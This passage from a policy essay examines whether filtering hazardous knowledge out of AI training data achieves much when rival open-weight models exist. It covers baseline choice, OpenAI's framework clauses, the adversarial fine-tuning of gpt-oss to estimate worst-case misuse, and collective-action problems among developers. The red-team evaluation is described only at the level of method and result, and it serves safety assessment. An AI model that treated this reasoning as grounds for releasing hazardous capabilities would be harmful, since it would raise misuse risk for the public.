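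Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. One of the six was the follow-up study on pandemic pathogens, which 1a3orn had already criticised for making no comparison with a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong.

The framework supports the argument against filtering when a model only repeats what is on Wikipedia, because removing that knowledge from the model leaves the existing risk unchanged. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology reasoned similarly about language models in general. According to Peppin and colleagues, it concluded in January 2024 that the models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon, because they provided no information that wasn't already online.

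However, the marginal risk isn't always small when an older tool serves the same purpose. People have long used Photoshop to make sexual images of others without their consent, yet Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight image models add considerable risk. Users can adapt these models to a particular victim, and people with no editing skill can then use the adapted models. A supporter of filtering could make the same point about a model that explains a toxicology handbook to a beginner.

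The answers can also go out of date quickly. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models that find software flaws posed a low marginal risk. They knew of no successful misuse and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Anterola and colleagues report that no model released before 2026 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in six of ten attempts. Mythos Preview is a closed model, so its result doesn't refute the 2024 judgment about open-weight models, but it is a reason to repeat the analysis.

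### How a 10% increase becomes 61%

Kapoor and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to the analyst, and that choice can determine the answer. Suppose the risk of a successful attack with the tools of 2021 is set at 100, and five developers then release models in turn, each raising the risk by 10% over its previous level.

| Release | Risk afterwards | Increase over the previous level | Increase over 2021 |
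|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |

The fifth developer can truthfully report that its model adds 10% to the risk from existing models, even though the public now faces 61% more risk than it did in 2021. If a regulator forbade any release that raised risk by more than 25%, all five releases would pass if the increase were measured from the latest models, but the third would fail if it were measured from the 2021 level.

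Both baselines should include the handbook, but they suit different questions. A developer who wants to predict what its own filter will change this year should count every model that attackers can get. That baseline is circular if the question is whether developers in general should filter, since the rival models are in it only because their developers decided not to filter.

Developers could have filtered the open-weight models that are already public, but nobody can now recall the copies. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about image models, noting that people will keep misusing the old ones even if every future model has robust safeguards. For decisions about new models, an unfiltered model that thousands of people have already downloaded is therefore more like the handbook than like a rival's next release.

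### What developers compare themselves with

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, judges whether a capability is dangerous against a fixed baseline. It tracks a category of capability only if the harm it could cause passes five tests. One is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with existing tools (those of 2021, for example) and no frontier AI. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This baseline excludes rival chatbots, so the fifth model in the example would not count as safe just because the other four supply the same knowledge.

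The baseline changes once a model has crossed a threshold and OpenAI has to decide how well to protect it. The company's safety advisers then consider the risk that already comes from other developers' models. A separate clause applies when a rival has released a system with High or "Critical" capability (the next level up) and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower its own requirements, provided that it:

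- judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause's conditions make it narrower than this report suggests, but they may not restrain OpenAI much. If the rival has published weights with no protection, almost any safeguard is more protective. The condition about overall risk could also allow every step in the 10% example, since each developer would add only a modest amount to a level of risk that others had already raised.

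The clause covers safeguards in general, but a developer could use the same reasoning to drop a hazard filter. If a rival's unfiltered model is available, the developer can say that its own filter no longer reduces overall risk. That may well be true, so the clause is hard to criticise when each decision is considered separately.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, keeps the 2021 baseline for its middle tier of biological and chemical risk. The lowest tier has no baseline date and includes models that offer little advantage over search engines or "publicly available information". A developer could argue that this phrase covers any open-weight models available at the time.

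OpenAI may soon change its approach. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company thought its Preparedness Framework no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI was still applying the framework the next month, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The clause on rivals would matter more at that threshold than it has so far.

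Anterola and colleagues note that Google DeepMind measures cyberattack uplift relative to a world without generative AI, which keeps rival models out of the baseline. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds describe what a model can do but specify no baseline. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold.

### OpenAI's test of its open-weight model

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI compared the model with both kinds of baseline. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to estimate the worst that attackers could do with it. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could modify a finished model but not build one from scratch. They made adversarial versions of gpt-oss and compared them with three open-weight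 models from other companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the adversarial gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one, where it led by one point. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but not by much. On four outside tests, it averaged about three to five points more than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary version of gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk, and OpenAI released it.

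The comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's danger relative to its rivals, because the researchers did not make adversarial versions of the other models. But some of the results had margins of error of several points, so the tests could easily have missed a modest increase in risk. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking also came out while the work was under way, too late for the outside tests, so those results include only one of the three rivals.

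OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, in addition to the comparison with rival models, the company's safety advisers considered whether the adversarial versions reached the High threshold and decided that they did not. The biology threshold refers to the tools of 2021, so gpt-oss passed against a fixed baseline as well as one that moves as rival models improve. Wallace and colleagues also warn developers to consider absolute risk, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could take open-weight models to High or Critical capability.

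The study provides less evidence about filtering. Besides removing hazardous text, OpenAI had roughly halved the biology material in several of the datasets it used for gpt-oss. The model's biology scores were still similar to those of o4-mini, a closed model for which OpenAI had not made this reduction. Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering brought no "easy wins". But halving a collection of biology texts differs greatly from removing every text about a particular danger, because a fact that appears in a hundred documents will usually still appear in about fifty of them after the cut.

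The researchers also did not train gpt-oss on the hazardous documents that the filter had removed, although they acknowledge that this might have made it more capable. To apply the marginal-benefit argument to gpt-oss, a critic would need to know how far ahead of its rivals an unfiltered version would have been. The filter achieved nothing if the unfiltered version would have had the same lead as the filtered one, but if it would have been twenty points ahead, the small marginal risk that OpenAI reported was partly due to the filter. In that case, it would be a mistake to cite the result as a reason to stop filtering.

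### How close rival models are now

Open-weight models trail the leading closed models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since the best closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index of ability.

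The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a separate Epoch AI index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

How far open models appear to lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones, possibly because developers of open-weight models have trained on the public questions or similar ones. If so, rankings based on public tests exaggerate how good a substitute these models are.

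The lag is a rough estimate of how long one developer's filter can make a difference. If the leading developer filters its model, attackers can get similar help from an open-weight model about three to seven months later, as long as that model is unfiltered. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to the leading models in general ability, but Moonshot removed hacking-related data from its training, so its overall score is a poor guide to how much it would help a hacker.

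A few months of protection may still be valuable if defenders use them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which defenders have a temporary advantage and should find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Flaws repaired during the window stay repaired after it closes. A three-month delay in the spread of knowledge about a toxin is less clearly useful to a hospital, unless someone is about to finish an antidote or a test for it.

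### Why every developer can say that its filter achieves little

Suppose the developers of the five releases decide separately whether to filter. Suppose also that the releases come three months apart, that attackers always use the most dangerous model available, and that a filter removes everything a model would have added to the risk. If only the third developer filters, the risk stays at 121 for three months instead of rising to 133. The fourth model then raises it to 146, as it would have done without the third developer's filter.

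The third developer's filter therefore prevents 12 points of risk for three months. Repeating this calculation for each developer acting alone and adding the five results gives about 183 point-months (points of risk multiplied by months). But if all five filter, the risk stays at 100 for the 15 months from the first release, which prevents about 515 point-months. The separate estimates are each correct, but they add up to little more than a third of that joint effect.

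Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic as calling safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind as saying that its measures will protect society effectively only if other relevant organisations provide similar protection. These statements can support an appeal for cooperation, but a developer could also cite them to explain why it stopped taking precautions.

How hard it is for developers to cooperate depends partly on what they want. In a hypothetical case, ten developers have equally capable open-weight models. If all of them filter, the public gains protection worth 60 units, and each filter has drawbacks worth 3 units. A single unfiltered model would cancel the protection, because attackers would choose it.

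A developer who cares about the public will filter if it thinks the others are likely enough to filter too. If it gives each of the other nine an independent 80% chance of filtering, the chance that all nine will is about 13%, and the expected value of its own filter is 60 × 0.13 − 3, or about 5 units. At 70% each, the chance that all nine will filter falls to 4%, and the expected value is slightly negative. Developers with the same good intentions could all filter or all refuse to, depending on what they expect of one another.

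A developer that cares only about its own profits has a different reason to refuse. It pays the full cost of the filter but receives very little of the public benefit, so it would prefer not to filter even if it knew everyone else would. Reliable information about rivals' training data could persuade the first kind of developer to filter, but the second kind would need a legal penalty or customers who insist on filtering.

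The example also assumes that any unfiltered model is equally useful to attackers. A closed model whose developer screens conversations is less useful to a poisoner than to a clinician, who can usually explain why they are asking. A year-old open-weight model may be too weak to replace the latest model. Like handbooks, rival models count against a filter only if premises 3 to 5 hold for them. Premise 5, that attackers will switch, is probably the easiest to satisfy, since the life-science platform in Anthropic's misuse report switched models automatically.

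### A fixed baseline, a common floor or a rule for leaders

With a fixed baseline, small increases in risk add up instead of becoming part of the baseline. If the limit were 25% above the risk in 2021, the third developer in the example would have to filter or withhold its model. But if the fourth and fifth developers ignore the limit, the third developer's filter protects the public for only three months, and the developer still has to pay for it.

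A 2021 baseline also becomes outdated. People have published new papers and videos since then, and attackers can use them whatever AI developers do. A sensible version of the rule would add these sources as they appear and continue to exclude AI models, but it would have to make an exception for open-weight models that nobody can recall. Each exception would raise the baseline, so developers who released a model without checking whether the rule allowed it would loosen the rule for later developers. A limit on the total increase from all models since 2021 would avoid this, but once existing models had reached the limit, new ones would have to withhold knowledge that attackers already had.

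Common standards address the collective problem more directly. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for all companies and a shared way of measuring it, while leaving each company free to be stricter. A model reaches their lowest cybersecurity threshold if it can complete the simulated network attack at all, with a fixed computing budget and a number of trials chosen in advance. It would then need stronger safeguards, even if ten rival models could also complete the attack.

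This proposal is less detailed for the subjects where developers use hazard filters most often. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological risk too limited to support a numerical threshold. They also acknowledge that no existing body can enforce a common minimum. California's law, for example, penalises a developer for breaking its own published rules but not for having weaker rules than its competitors. A standard would also have to cover the developers of open-weight models in China and elsewhere, because the release of one capable, unfiltered model could undo much of the benefit.

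The remaining option is to filter only when a model would otherwise be the public's most capable source of hazardous knowledge. This fits the marginal-benefit argument because it limits filtering to cases where attackers have no equally good model to switch to. Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier of hacking ability is close to this rule. Under the rule, developers whose models are well behind would have to do little, and defenders could still use knowledge that attackers can already get from another model.

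The rule works only if developers apply it strictly. If an unfiltered model is allowed to match the best one available but not exceed it, the risk stays the same. If the model is allowed to be slightly better, the rule permits the same series of 10% increases as before. Wallace and colleagues described the adversarial gpt-oss as within the margin of error of existing open-weight models, or marginally above them, on biology tests. A developer could describe every release in the example similarly.

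Timing is another difficulty, because a developer has to choose its filter before training, when it can't be sure which models its rivals will have released by the time it finishes. But filtering unnecessarily is the easier mistake to correct, because the developer can restore the knowledge with further training on the discarded text. If it leaves the knowledge in and then finds that its model is the most capable available, it has no equally reliable way to remove it. A developer that can't predict its rivals' releases can therefore filter first and decide just before its own release whether to restore what it removed.
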